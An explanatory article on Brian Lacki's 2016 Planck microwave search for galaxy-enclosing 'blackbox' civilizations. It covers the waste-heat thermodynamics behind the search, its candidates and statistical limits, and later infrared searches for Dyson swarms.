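# Lacki's null result for galaxy-spanning civilizations and its waste-heat assumptions

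## Why Lacki looked for cold galaxies

*Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, a 2016 paper by the astronomer Brian Lacki, argues that no civilization in the observable universe has taken over a whole galaxy. Lacki searched for the heat of very large engineering works, a way of looking for extraterrestrial intelligence that doesn't depend on anyone sending a signal. Most earlier searches of this kind looked for structures at a few hundred kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), warm enough to live in. Lacki looked instead for galaxies only slightly warmer than the cosmic microwave background (CMB), the radiation left from the early universe, which fills all of space and is now at 2.725 K. He found none in microwave data from the Planck satellite.

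The choice of temperature is the unusual part of the paper. It rests on arguments about energy, computation and the supply of raw material.

### The Kardashev scale and the Dyson sphere

The term "Type III" comes from a scale published in 1964 by the Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev. He was asking how powerful a transmitter would have to be for ordinary radio telescopes to detect it across interstellar distances, and he sorted civilizations by the power available to them. Nielsen (2014) quotes the original definitions in *What Kardashev Really Said*. A Type I civilization was close to the Earth's 1964 level, about 4 × 10¹² watts. A Type II civilization harnesses the output of its star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. A Type III civilization possesses energy on the scale of its own galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts. Later writers raised the Type I threshold to all the sunlight that reaches a planet,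 and Lacki follows them, but the Type III threshold did not change. The Milky Way's stars together emit about 65 billion times the Sun's power, or 2.5 × 10³⁷ watts.

Four years before Kardashev, the physicist Freeman Dyson described what a Type II civilization might build, in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960). He argued that population pressure would drive an industrial species to use all of its star's light within a few thousand years. Using the solar system as a model, he estimated that taking Jupiter apart would need as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years. Spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, Jupiter's matter would form a layer two or three metres thick, enough for living space and machinery. A Dyson sphere is a swarm of separate collectors, each on its own orbit, which together capture much of a star's light. The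 astronomer Jason Wright points out in *Dyson Spheres* (2020) that Dyson did not have a solid shell in mind, and that Dyson soon afterwards called one "mechanically impossible".

### Why the light comes out again as heat

A swarm can use starlight but cannot keep it. Wright puts the energy balance in one line:

α + ε = γ + ν

α is the share of the star's power that the swarm absorbs, and ε is any power it generates by other means, in the same units. On the other side of the equation, γ is the heat it radiates away, and ν is whatever leaves in another form, such as a radio beam or a laser. The equation has no term for storage because no ordinary store is big enough. The Sun gives off enough energy to unbind every atom of Jupiter in under 1,000 years, and enough to unbind itself in about 30 million. A civilization that stored a star's output in batteries or lifted weights would run out of room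 almost at once by astronomical standards. The one exception Wright finds plausible is turning the energy into matter, such as antimatter.

In a steady state, as much energy leaves the swarm as arrives. Computing, growing food or moving goods inside it only degrades the energy, which eventually leaves as low-temperature radiation, called waste heat.

Some heat must leave even if the builders export all the useful work they can. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, explains this in terms of entropy. Starlight brings in both energy and entropy. Work carries out energy but no entropy, and entropy can't be destroyed, so some of the energy must leave as heat to remove the entropy. Heat *Q* at temperature *T* carries entropy *Q*/*T*, so a colder exhaust removes the same entropy with less energy and leaves more for other uses.

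The temperature of that exhaust depends on the area of the radiating surface. Each square metre of a perfect radiator gives off σ*T*⁴ watts, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in SI units, so a larger surface radiating the same total power is cooler. A full sphere around the Sun would be about 394 K at the Earth's distance and about 278 K at twice that distance. Dyson therefore expected a dark object at 200 to 300 K, shining near a wavelength of 10 microns, in what astronomers now call the mid-infrared.

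### The trouble with a galaxy of habitats

The natural way to get from Type II to Type III is to surround every star in a galaxy with a habitable Dyson sphere. Lacki thought this would take far too much matter. To stay at a habitable temperature, a sphere needs a fixed area for each watt of starlight, so its area and mass must grow in proportion to the star's luminosity. With walls of 1,000 kg per square metre, about as heavy as a building's, a sphere would need 60 Earth masses of material for every solar luminosity.

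A habitable sphere around a star like the Sun would take a large but imaginable amount of material. Most of a galaxy's light, however, comes from much brighter stars. By the star counts Lacki uses, half of it comes from stars above roughly 800 solar luminosities, many of them red giants. A habitable sphere around a star of that luminosity needs 48,000 Earth masses, or about 150 Jupiters. Lacki estimates that a red giant with the mass of the Sun would need up to 1,000 Jupiters, which is about the mass of the star itself. Dismantling the star would not solve the problem, because stars are nearly all hydrogen and helium, and the walls need heavier elements. The builders would have to make these elements in fusion reactors the size of small stars, which might be easier to spot than the spheres.

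The figure of 800 solar luminosities is uncertain, since Lacki calls the star counts behind it a rough guide. Another set of counts, which covers only visible light, puts the halfway point at about 30 solar luminosities. Visible light undercounts red giants, which emit much of their power in the infrared, so the higher figure is probably better. But the argument holds with the lower figure too, because 30 solar luminosities would still require 1,800 Earth masses of building material, far more rock and metal than all the Sun's planets contain.

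The argument depends on the wall being thick. If the builders want only energy, they can use thin panels instead of habitats, and the shortage disappears. Lacki grants this but points out that if nobody lives on the panels, there is no reason to keep them at room temperature.

### The case for a blackbox

A colder exhaust allows more work to be extracted from starlight. A heat engine that runs between a hot source and a cold sink can turn at most a fraction 1 − *T*cold/*T*hot of the heat into work, a limit named after the engineer Sadi Carnot. For starlight at 5,000 K, the limit is 94% with an exhaust at 300 K and 99.9% with an exhaust at 3 K. Lacki correctly calls the warm sphere "sub-optimal", but a gain of six percentage points would be a weak motive for rebuilding a galaxy.

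Computation gives a much stronger reason to operate at low temperatures. Landauer's principle, published by the physicist Rolf Landauer in 1961, holds that erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. This minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K and a hundredth of that at 3 K, so the same starlight could power a hundred times as many erasures at the lower temperature. Lacki notes that a computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid this minimum, though correcting errors would still require erasure. An older proposal, the "Matrioshka brain", would use the same advantage around a single star by nesting swarms, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. The benefit of operating cold is disputed, as Wright finds that small, hot spheres generally make the best use of a limited mass.

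The CMB limits this cooling to 2.7 K, because a radiator cannot get colder than its surroundings without refrigeration, which takes work. To radiate a galaxy's worth of power at close to that temperature, a civilization needs an enormous surface, and Lacki proposes using the outside of the galaxy, the largest one available. The paper calls the result a blackbox, a whole galaxy inside an opaque screen that glows at a temperature only slightly above the CMB's. In 1985, Kardashev had already described a single galaxy-sized structure with a surface at 300 K and mentioned that temperatures as low as 3 K were possible.

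Lacki imagines the screen as "smart dust", grains that carry tiny computers, sensors and transmitters and drift among the stars. The dust could serve as a communication network, push interstellar gas around and perhaps house artificial intelligences. In a galaxy 100 billion times as luminous as the Sun, each grain, or "mote", could collect about 10⁻¹³ watts. At 3 K, that is enough for several billion bit erasures a second, in the range of an ordinary present-day computer. The screen would contain some 10⁵⁰ motes.

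Communication between the motes looks harder than computation. Neighbouring motes would float more than ten kilometres apart, and if each broadcast in all directions, thermal noise would limit a link to about one bit a month. Lacki proposes gathering the motes into clusters that aim their signals together.

### Wires instead of grains

In a spiral galaxy like the Milky Way, natural dust grains already absorb about half of the ultraviolet light and re-emit the energy at around 20 K. But they let long-wavelength radiation through, and a blackbox has to be opaque to its own thermal radiation, at wavelengths of about a millimetre. Solid grains absorb these wavelengths inefficiently because of their shape. A grain much smaller than the wavelength hardly interacts with the wave. One as large as the wavelength does, but its mass grows with the cube of its size, and most of that mass is in the interior,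 where it absorbs nothing.

A thin wire avoids the waste. A straight wire half a wavelength long is a dipole antenna, the simplest kind of radio aerial, and it resonates with the passing wave. Averaged over all directions and polarizations, an ideal one absorbs as if it had an area of

*A* = ½ × λ²/4π

where λ is the wavelength and the factor ½ appears because a wire responds to only one polarization. The wire's thickness does not enter. For a wavelength of one millimetre the area is about 0.04 square millimetres, several hundred times the shadow of a magnesium wire thin enough to be worth using. Lacki estimates that a dipole can match a normal dust grain with a thousandth of the mass.

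The wire must be at least a few atoms across, and its electrical resistance must stay below about 73 ohms, or it will absorb less well. A thick piece of cold metal easily meets the resistance limit, but in very fine wires electrons keep hitting the sides, which raises the resistance. At a few kelvins, this effect sets the minimum radius at around 100 nanometres, whereas the metal's bulk properties would have allowed a few nanometres. A screen of such wires still needs only about 3 milligrams of magnesium per square metre, compared with 1,000 kilograms for a habitat wall.

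Over a sphere with a radius of 10 kiloparsecs (about 33,000 light-years), the milligrams add up to a few million solar masses. The builders would have to extract this material from interstellar gas, where every useful element is rare, so the amount of gas they must sift matters more than the mass of the finished screen. Lacki's estimates for several conductors follow.

| Conductor | Mass of antennas (million solar masses) | Gas to sift (billion solar masses) |
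|---|---|---|
| Carbon nanotubes | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Magnesium | 1.9 | 3 |
| Iron | 7 | 6 |
| Aluminium | 2 | 50 |
| Copper | 10 | 13,000 |

The Milky Way has about 7 billion solar masses of interstellar gas. Copper or aluminium would take more gas than that, magnesium more than 40% of it, and iron nearly all of it. Carbon would take less than half a percent, but only if nanotubes (cylinders of carbon atoms about a nanometre wide) conduct as well in bulk as they do in theory.

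These figures are minimums for two more reasons. They assume a screen with an optical depth of 1, which still lets about 37% of the radiation straight through, and they count only the antennas. Lacki assumes that the rest of each mote, including the computer, weighs almost nothing. Carbon leaves plenty of room for extra weight, but magnesium leaves hardly any, so a computing blackbox made of metal looks doubtful.

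The motes would also be hard to maintain. Those on random orbits would collide after roughly 300,000 years, at speeds that no known material survives, so they would need to steer, repair themselves or move in orderly streams. Lacki is more hopeful about building them. Self-copying sheets a few nanometres thick could sweep up heavy elements as they drifted and multiply their number by 2.7 about every 19 million years, a short time compared with a galaxy's lifetime.

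All of this is meant to show that known physics and the matter in a galaxy are sufficient, not to predict that anyone would build with wires. On the carbon figures, they do appear to be sufficient. In the 1960s the West Ford Project created a small dipole cloud by putting a belt of copper dipoles into Earth orbit to reflect radio signals. By Lacki's account, it used only a few kilograms of metal.

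### Why the answer is about 4.5 K

The surface temperature of a blackbox follows from the same balance as that of a Dyson sphere, with one addition. The screen absorbs the CMB from outside as well as the galaxy's heat from inside, and must radiate both:

*T*⁴ = *L*/(4π*R*²σ) + *T*CMB⁴

The Milky Way's luminosity *L* is 65 billion solar luminosities, or 2.5 × 10³⁷ watts. A screen with a radius *R* of 10 kiloparsecs has an area of 1.2 × 10⁴² square metres, so each square metre must radiate about 21 microwatts of the galaxy's own power. Dividing by σ gives 367 K⁴ for the first term, and the CMB adds 2.725⁴, or 55 K⁴. The sum is 422 K⁴, and its fourth root gives a screen temperature of about 4.5 K.

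That is 1.8 K above the CMB, somewhat more than the "about a K" in Lacki's introduction. A screen of 16 kiloparsecs would bring the excess down to 1 K. The difference matters little to the motive, since erasing a bit at 4.5 K still takes about 66 times less energy than at 300 K. A lone cold Dyson sphere would not do much better, because Wright estimates that starlight from the rest of the galaxy keeps the surroundings of a star like the Sun at about 4 K.

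The outside stays at 4.5 K whatever happens inside, as long as the power finally leaves as heat through a surface of that size. Thick dust could trap heat and keep the interior much warmer, and the inhabitants could pass the energy through any number of machines before releasing it, without changing the outside temperature. At 4.5 K the screen glows at wavelengths around a millimetre, where Planck had mapped the sky, and emits practically nothing at the 10 microns where searches for Dyson spheres had concentrated.

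## What the Planck search found and which temperatures remain open

Lacki searched existing data from the Planck satellite, which had mapped the whole sky at nine frequencies between 30 and 857 GHz. Planck's team had published a catalogue of compact sources, which are small spots brighter than their surroundings, and a distant blackbox should appear as one of them. The main result comes from the microwave channels at 100 and 217 GHz, or wavelengths of 3.0 and 1.4 millimetres. The search leaves the far infrared largely open, although people sometimes describe the paper as a far-infrared search.

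### From 781 matches to nine candidates

Brightness in a single channel isn't enough to distinguish a blackbox from other sources, so Lacki compared pairs of channels. He matched a source at 100 GHz with one at 217 GHz if they lay within half a degree of each other and each was the other's nearest neighbour in the other channel. This gave 781 matches from the catalogue's 1,742 sources at 100 GHz and 2,135 at 217 GHz.

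For each match he calculated the spectral slope, which measures how fast the brightness *F* rises with frequency ν:

*s* = ln(*F*₂/*F*₁) / ln(ν₂/ν₁)

Planck's catalogue records only the excess over the CMB. Between 100 and 217 GHz, the slope of this excess is 0.91 for a screen barely warmer than the CMB and rises to a limit of 2 for hotter screens. Most microwave sources fall outside this range, because radio galaxies usually fade towards higher frequencies and ordinary dust brightens faster than a blackbox would. Lacki found nine sources with slopes in this range or within twice their measurement error of it.

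| Source | Slope | What it is | Why it is not a blackbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGC 253, M82, NGC 891 | 1.82, 1.29, 1.21 | Nearby starburst galaxies, which form stars unusually fast | Spectrum steepens with frequency |
| NGC 1068 | 1.10 | Galaxy with a bright active nucleus | Spectrum steepens with frequency |
| NGC 460 | 0.95 | Star cluster in the Small Magellanic Cloud | Spectrum steepens with frequency |
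| Dobashi 6193, CB 28 | 1.54, 0.79 | Dust clouds in the Milky Way | Clouds also show in infrared and optical images |
| CW Leo | 1.86 | Old star inside thick shells of dust | Well-known star |
| Source near UW CMi | 0.62 | Uncertain | Missing at 143 GHz |

The steepening matters because a blackbox's slope always gets shallower towards higher frequencies. In the galaxies and the star cluster, much of the light at 100 GHz comes from fast electrons or hot gas, while dust dominates at 217 GHz, so the spectrum steepens. CW Leo resembles a blackbox more closely because its dust shells hide the star almost completely, making it a natural blackbox on the scale of a single star. Searches for Dyson spheres also find such stars.

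The last source lies near the variable star UW CMi, in a region crossed by a filament of dust. Planck detected it faintly at 100 GHz, with a brightness of 302 ± 65 millijanskys (a jansky, the usual unit of radio brightness, is 10⁻²⁶ watts per square metre per hertz). A blackbox that bright at 100 GHz would reach at least 480 millijanskys at 143 GHz, above the catalogue's limit of 177, yet the catalogue lists no detection at that frequency. Lacki could not explain the 100 GHz signal, but the lack of a detection at 143 GHz is good evidence against a blackbox.

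### How far away a blackbox would show

The null result applies only within the search's range, which for a shrouded Milky Way extends to redshift 0.17. The universe has expanded by 17% since light from that distance left its source.

The CMB was 17% warmer then, at 3.19 K. For a screen with a radius of 10 kiloparsecs, the temperature formula then gives T⁴ = 367 + 103 = 470 K⁴, so T = 4.66 K. The expansion of the universe also lowers the observed temperature by the same factor of 1.17, so the screen would appear at about 4.0 K.

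At 100 GHz, a 4.0 K surface is brighter than the 2.725 K background by 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ watts per square metre per hertz per steradian (the unit of solid angle). The screen would look like a disc less than seven arcseconds across, which covers 8.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ steradians. Multiplying the two gives 2.7 × 10⁻²⁷ watts per square metre per hertz, or 0.27 janskys.

The catalogue's limit at 100 GHz is 0.269 janskys, so it could contain a shrouded Milky Way out to redshift 0.17, a present-day distance of 720 megaparsecs, or about 2.3 billion light-years. At that distance, the galaxy would give about 0.7 janskys at 217 GHz, far above the limit of 0.152 there, so the 100 GHz channel alone sets the range. A brighter galaxy, of 100 billion solar luminosities, would be visible to 820 megaparsecs, and one as faint as a Magellanic Cloud, at a billion solar luminosities, only to 140.

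### One in 810,000 galaxies

Lacki combined these ranges with published counts of galaxies of each mass and with the 66% of the sky that both channels cover. The search would have detected a blackbox in any of about 3.0 million galaxies.

Two corrections turn this into a limit. The catalogue is about 90% complete in each channel, so a blackbox would have appeared in both about 81% of the time. Chance matters too. If the search should have found 3.0 blackboxes on average, it would still have found none 5% of the time, so 3.0 is the largest average that fits a null result at 95% confidence. The upper limit on the share of galaxies is therefore

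3.0 / (0.81 × 3.0 million) = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶

or one in 810,000.

This figure depends on the identification of the nine candidates and on brightness measurements that treat every source as a point. A more conservative limit uses the 70 and 143 GHz channels, where no source passed the test even when the measurements allowed for extended sources. The 70 GHz channel is less sensitive and reaches only 610,000 galaxies, which gives a limit of one in 166,000. A third way of measuring brightness weakens the limit by roughly another factor of ten.

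All these limits are much weaker than the claim in the paper's title, "do not exist". *Extragalactic SETI* (Zackrisson, Calissendorff and colleagues, 2015) cites a count of at least 100 billion large galaxies in the observable universe, so a rate of one in 810,000 would allow about 120,000 blackboxes among them. The Planck result shows that blackboxes are very rare, but concluding that they do not exist needs further argument. Lacki estimated that a full check of the Planck catalogue could cover 27 million galaxies, and that a deeper survey by the South Pole Telescope could add 22 million, but did not carry out either check.

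The claim about the whole observable universe is better founded for clusters of galaxies. Planck could detect a screen with a radius of 3 megaparsecs around a rich cluster at redshift 0.7, and light from that distance has travelled for almost half the age of the universe. Lacki counted about 30,000 rich clusters out to redshift 0.5 and set an upper limit of one in 8,200 on the share that have one. But there was less reason to expect such screens, since he estimated that a cluster has only about a tenth of the magnesium or iron that a metal screen would need.

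Thin screens are harder to detect because a screen's brightness falls roughly in proportion to its optical depth, and the volume in which the search could detect it falls as the 3/2 power of its brightness. At an optical depth of 0.1, the upper limit is about one in 30,000 galaxies, and at 0.01 it weakens to one in 800. This is a weakness of the search because a galaxy has little metal available for a full screen.

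### The far-infrared window

The Planck limits apply to screens no more than a few kelvins warmer than the CMB. A hotter, smaller structure with the same power output emits most of its light at shorter wavelengths. By the calculation above, Planck could detect a 30 K galaxy with the Milky Way's luminosity only out to about 66 megaparsecs at 100 GHz. The volume within that distance is less than a thousandth of the volume for a blackbox at 4.5 K. Planck's higher-frequency channels would detect these hotter objects farther away, but Lacki did not search those channels for them.

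Mid-infrared searches mostly start at 100 K or above. The far-infrared window lies between these and the Planck search, at temperatures of tens of kelvins, where the emission peaks at wavelengths around 100 microns.

This temperature range is hard to rule out because natural dust, at around 20 K, also emits brightly in the far infrared. Such emission is therefore not a sign of engineering by itself. Lacki suggests comparing a galaxy's dust with its gas. Because wires absorb so much for their mass, an astronomer who mistook them for ordinary dust would greatly overestimate the dust's mass, perhaps putting it above that of the galaxy's gas.

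In 2016 the best data for such a test came from AKARI, a Japanese infrared satellite. Lacki estimated that its far-infrared survey could rule out galaxies at 30 K with the Milky Way's luminosity out to about 200 megaparsecs, but he did not search the survey's sources for them.

Another method does not depend on the temperature of the waste heat. Dyson spheres would dim a galaxy but would not change its gravity, so it would rotate at the same speed. In normal spirals, rotation speed and luminosity are closely correlated (the Tully–Fisher relation). James Annis used this relation in 1999 to look for galaxies at least four times too faint for their speed, and found none among 57 disk galaxies.

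Zackrisson and colleagues repeated the test on 1,359 disk galaxies and found 11 outliers. Four had clearly wrong catalogue distances, and the shapes and infrared brightness of all 11 suggested ordinary explanations. The team set a conservative upper limit of 3% on the share of disk galaxies with galaxy-spanning civilizations, and a tentative limit of 0.3% if all the outliers are natural.

This limit extends into the far-infrared window, but it is thousands of times weaker than the Planck limit. It also doesn't cover the most extreme cases, because a galaxy with more than about 90% of its light blocked would probably not have been in the catalogue. Both searches could therefore have missed a complete screen at 30 K.

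### Searches for warm galaxies

Warm waste heat has had more attention. In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues published the main search of the Ĝ project (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technology), which used data from WISE, a NASA satellite that mapped the sky in the mid-infrared. They examined about 100,000 galaxies and found none whose colours clearly required waste heat to explain. Lacki calculates from this result that at most one in 33,000 galaxies turns at least 85% of its starlight into heat at 100 to 600 K. Galaxies that convert a smaller share were harder to exclude, because dusty galaxies have similar colours.

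Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer, checked 93 of the survey's most extreme galaxies the same year. In ordinary star-forming galaxies, infrared and radio brightness rise together, because the massive stars that heat the dust also produce radio-emitting electrons when they explode. Waste heat would raise only the infrared brightness. Most of the 93 had the radio emission expected of natural galaxies.

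In *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) returned to the WISE data to limit waste heat at 150 to 600 K in 19,617 nearby galaxies. To cap each galaxy's waste heat, they counted all of its light at 12 or 22 microns as possible waste heat, added three times the measurement error, and subtracted nothing for stars or dust. The median cap at 300 K is 535 million solar luminosities, or 1.8% of the 30 billion they assume for the starlight of a typical large galaxy. Over the full temperature range, the median cap runs from 1.7% to 2.9% of that starlight. Their limit for the whole population is 3/19,617, or about one in 6,500.

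That limit holds only for very large amounts of waste heat. For smaller amounts, Huang and colleagues count the galaxies whose caps lie below a chosen threshold and treat them as a search that found nothing. At 300 K and a threshold of 21% of the assumed starlight, this includes about 95% of the sample and gives a limit of 0.016%. But a galaxy that produced that much heat would have a cap above the threshold, so the count would exclude it. The caps rule out that much heat in the 95%, but the other 980 or so galaxies remain possible hosts. The one-in-6,500 figure avoids this problem only above 48 billion solar luminosities, the highest cap in the sample at 300 K.

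Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) raise other objections to the same work in *The G Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*. The percentages are based on a single luminosity for every galaxy, and the method can set an upper limit on waste heat but cannot detect it. Huang and colleagues also removed galaxies with the colours of starbursts or active nuclei, which a galaxy hosting a civilization might also have. They acknowledge this and report that the limits hardly change without the cut. This is weak reassurance because the limits depend mainly on the number of galaxies.

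Curtis and colleagues instead modelled 129 nearby galaxies individually, using brightness measurements in up to 24 bands from the ultraviolet to 24 microns. They fitted each galaxy's stars, dust and active nucleus together, then repeated the fit with a swarm of Dyson spheres added. A swarm must remove as much energy from the visible light as it adds in the infrared, a constraint that a colour search ignores. They counted a detection only if the swarm improved the fit by much more than any two extra parameters would.

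In a test with artificial 300 K swarms added to the data, the fits detected half of the swarms in elliptical galaxies once the covering fraction reached 4 to 5%, but in dusty spirals this took about 20%. In the real data, the fits did not favour a swarm in any galaxy. For quiet elliptical and similar galaxies, the median upper limit on the covering fraction was 0.3%. These limits on individual galaxies are far stricter than colours alone can give, but the sample is small. It limits swarms covering 25% of a galaxy's starlight to fewer than 2.6% of similar galaxies.

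NGC 1068, one of Lacki's nine candidates, was also hard to interpret here because the hot dust around its nucleus closely resembles waste heat. The fit assigned 18% of the galaxy's starlight to a swarm at about 480 K. When the team left out the centre, the figure fell to 10%, with errors large enough to allow almost zero. The fit with a swarm was still not good enough to count as a detection.

Curtis and colleagues also criticize the Planck search's limits, saying they "only constrain galaxies that are completely cloaked at very low temperatures". They are right about temperature but not entirely right about complete cloaking, because Lacki also gives rough limits for thin screens. Those limits do not cover a civilization that encloses only some of its stars. Huang and colleagues overstate what the search rules out when they write that the microwave data disfavour blackboxes at any temperature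 far below 100 K.

Neither 2026 study rules out swarms cold enough to emit mainly in the far infrared. Huang and colleagues go no lower than 150 K, and the limits of Curtis and colleagues apply only above 100 K. A swarm below about 25 K would emit outside all of their bands, and any number of cold spheres could fit the data if the galaxy were assumed to have more stars. Even at 100 K, swarms are hard to detect in dusty galaxies. In a test on 15 galaxies, the method detected almost no 100 K swarms in spirals and irregular galaxies until the swarms covered about half the starlight.

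Curtis and colleagues added far-infrared data from Herschel, a European space telescope, for two galaxies. In NGC 7592, a pair of merging galaxies, the fitted swarm had a temperature of 53 K, which they interpret as ordinary dust. The temperature alone can't prove this, because waste heat could also be at 53 K, but the fit did not need a swarm, which is better evidence for dust.

They argue that PRIMA, a proposed far-infrared space telescope, would help most with cold swarms. It would cover wavelengths from 24 to 261 microns, measure the cold dust directly and extend the limits to swarms below about 150 K. It would help less with galaxies like NGC 1068. In simulated data containing a swarm, PRIMA could not separate it from the active nucleus, but mid-infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope could, even without PRIMA.

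A swarm at 20 K would still have the same temperature as natural dust, so PRIMA's measurements would need to be combined with a second test. Curtis and colleagues suggest using the colour of the light from hydrogen gas. Dust absorbs and reddens this light, whereas their model swarm dims all colours equally, so a galaxy with strong infrared emission but little reddening might contain a swarm. In their simulations at 300 K, the test worked well for groups of galaxies but was rarely conclusive for a single galaxy, even when the swarm blocked half the starlight.

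## Must a galaxy-spanning civilization give off detectable waste heat?

If known physics holds, a civilization that captures most of a galaxy's starlight must release the energy, at least partly as heat. Astronomers could still have missed a galaxy-spanning civilization if it sent most of its energy out in another form, radiated at a temperature that no survey covers well, or captured only a small part of the starlight. Physics tightly limits what anyone can do with captured energy, but the temperature and the share of starlight depend more on what the builders want, which nobody knows.

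### Storing the energy or sending it elsewhere

Suppose a civilization collected the Milky Way's starlight and stored the energy. Lacki notes that batteries and other chemical stores hold at most about one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) per atom. The galaxy's 7 billion solar masses of interstellar gas contain about 8 × 10⁶⁶ atoms, counting them all as hydrogen. Batteries made from that gas would hold 1.3 × 10⁴⁸ joules. Starlight, at 2.5 × 10³⁷ watts, would fill them in about 1,700 years, long before a signal could cross the galaxy.

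Lacki suggests that moving stars might store more energy. The Milky Way's stars weigh about ten times as much as its gas and orbit at roughly 220 kilometres per second. Doubling their kinetic energy would use about 4 million years of starlight, which is still very little compared with the galaxy's age of more than 10 billion years.

If a civilization turned starlight into matter instead, its galaxy could easily hold the result. The Milky Way's starlight is equivalent to only 0.0044 solar masses a year, or 44 million solar masses over 10 billion years. But the conversion would still have to give off heat to carry away the starlight's entropy. For a sphere at the Earth's distance from a star like the Sun, Wright (2020) calculates that at most 97% of the light could become antimatter or a radio beam. The other 3% would leave as heat at about 160 K, roughly as much as the WISE limits of Huang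 and colleagues allow in a typical nearby galaxy. A larger, colder sphere would emit less heat. The main evidence against such galaxies would then be the rotation test for missing starlight, which is much weaker.

A reversible computer escapes Landauer's minimum except when it corrects errors. Ordinary logic gates lose information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so an output of 0 does not reveal which input produced it. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that such a machine can carry out any computation.

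Reversible computing lowers the energy a civilization needs, but does not remove the heat from starlight it has already captured. If collectors absorb a star's whole output and the computers use 1% of it, the other 99% still warms the collectors and leaves as heat. Reversible computing would hide a civilization only if it led the civilization to build fewer collectors.

Builders could also get rid of energy as radio waves or particles. Lacki points out that the radio sky is so faint that at most a hundred-thousandth of the universe's luminosity can go into broadcasts. If each civilization turned all its starlight into radio, at most about one in 100,000 galaxies could host one. He cites similar limits for gamma rays, neutrinos, low-frequency gravitational waves and the most energetic cosmic rays. The neutrino limit is the least secure, since low-energy neutrinos are very hard to detect. Lacki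 (2018), in *Sunscreen*, still lists neutrinos as a possible loophole.

The same paper considers heat beamed away from the Earth. Confining the heat to a hundredth as much of the sky would take a mirror or lens with a hundred times the area, which around a blackbox means a structure ten times as wide as the galaxy. Beams pointing at random would hide little, because the few that hit the Earth would look brighter and be visible from farther away, so the builders would have to avoid us deliberately.

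### Screens colder than the sky

Lacki also considers a civilization that could break the laws of thermodynamics. If it could create energy, it would have more heat to shed and would be easier to find. If it could destroy energy, or recycle the same energy forever, it might emit no heat at all. No search for waste heat could rule out such a civilization, although its galaxy would still be missing its starlight.

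A civilization that could get around the second law might also refrigerate its blackbox below the CMB's temperature. The screen would then absorb more energy from the CMB than it emitted, and the civilization could use the difference. The CMB delivers about 3.7 × 10³⁶ watts to a screen 10 kiloparsecs in radius, or 15% of the Milky Way's starlight.

Such a screen would appear as a negative source, a spot fainter than the surrounding sky, because it would block the CMB behind it and emit weaker radiation. At 100 GHz, a screen of this size cooled by 1 K would have a flux of about −1 jansky from 250 megaparsecs away. Galaxy clusters also look like negative sources at low frequencies, because their hot gas pushes CMB photons to higher energies. Clusters look bright at those higher frequencies, however, while a refrigerated screen would be dark at every frequency. Lacki concludes that astronomers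 studying the Planck maps would already have noticed large screens. This is reasonable because natural variations in the CMB are only tens of millionths of a kelvin, but he did not search for negative sources himself.

One kind of refrigerated screen could cool below the CMB without breaking any physical laws. It would exchange heat with the background of neutrinos left over from the early universe, which should now be at 1.95 K. The screen would have to be opaque to low-energy neutrinos, and no known material is.

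### How cold the heat would be

Lacki argues for a blackbox at about 3 K as a way to get the most computation out of starlight. Wright prefers small, hot spheres, based on a 2023 analysis of the same goal.

He starts from entropy. Radiation of power *L* at temperature *T* carries entropy at a rate of 4*L*/3*T*. Starlight at temperature *T*★ brings some in, and the sphere's heat takes more away. Computing can generate the difference, and each erasure uses *k* ln 2 of it, so the maximum number of erasures per second is

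*r* = (4/3) × *L*/(*k* ln 2) × (1/*T* − 1/*T*★)

Suppose the sphere is a Matrioshka brain with two shells. The inner one, at *T*₁, contributes 1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*★ to the last bracket, and the outer one, at *T*₂, contributes 1/*T*₂ − 1/*T*₁. The *T*₁ terms cancel, so the sum is 1/*T*₂ − 1/*T*★, which is what the outer shell could contribute alone. If the engines are less than ideal, the inner shell lowers the total.

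That removes the reason for nesting shells, but a blackbox can do all its computing in one cold outer screen. The amount of material needed is a more serious objection. A sphere's temperature falls only as the square root of its radius, while its area grows as the square of the radius, so the computing rate rises as the fourth root of the area. Doubling the material raises the computing rate by about 20%, and it takes 16 times the material to double the rate.

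When material is very scarce, it is most useful close to the star, where each square metre catches the most light. Wright finds that the best distance for a single collector is about 1.6 times the star's radius, which is so close that melting would set the practical limit on how near it could be placed.

Lacki's thin wires greatly reduce the material needed for large screens, but they do the same for small ones. By his figures, a carbon-nanotube cloud at the Earth's distance from the Sun would need about 3 × 10¹⁸ kilograms, or twice that if it also caught visible light. Similar clouds around all the Milky Way's stars, scaled to their brightness, would take about 0.2 solar masses of carbon, compared with 70,000 for a carbon blackbox. The blackbox's builders would use some 350,000 times as much carbon to get roughly 85 times as many erasures.

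That is a small gain per kilogram, but it might still be worthwhile. Once the smaller clouds had captured all the starlight, more material would collect no more energy in that galaxy and could only make the computers colder. The interstellar gas holds about 15 million solar masses of carbon, so a shortage of material need not stop the builders. Wright agrees that without a limit on mass, the largest and coldest sphere computes the most. The disagreement is therefore about whether builders would need to economize on material. In his 2020 review, Wright considered temperatures near the background "strongly disfavored on practical grounds", unless being cold was the sphere's only purpose.

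The Planck limit on blackboxes holds whether or not Wright is right about what building one requires. If he is right, a Type III civilization is less likely to build one, so the absence of blackboxes is weaker evidence against such civilizations in general. Searches for warm galaxies would then be the more relevant test, but they may have looked for heat that was too cool. In 2016 Lacki listed temperatures of 600 to 3,000 K as unsearched, and the limits of Huang and colleagues also stop at 600 K.

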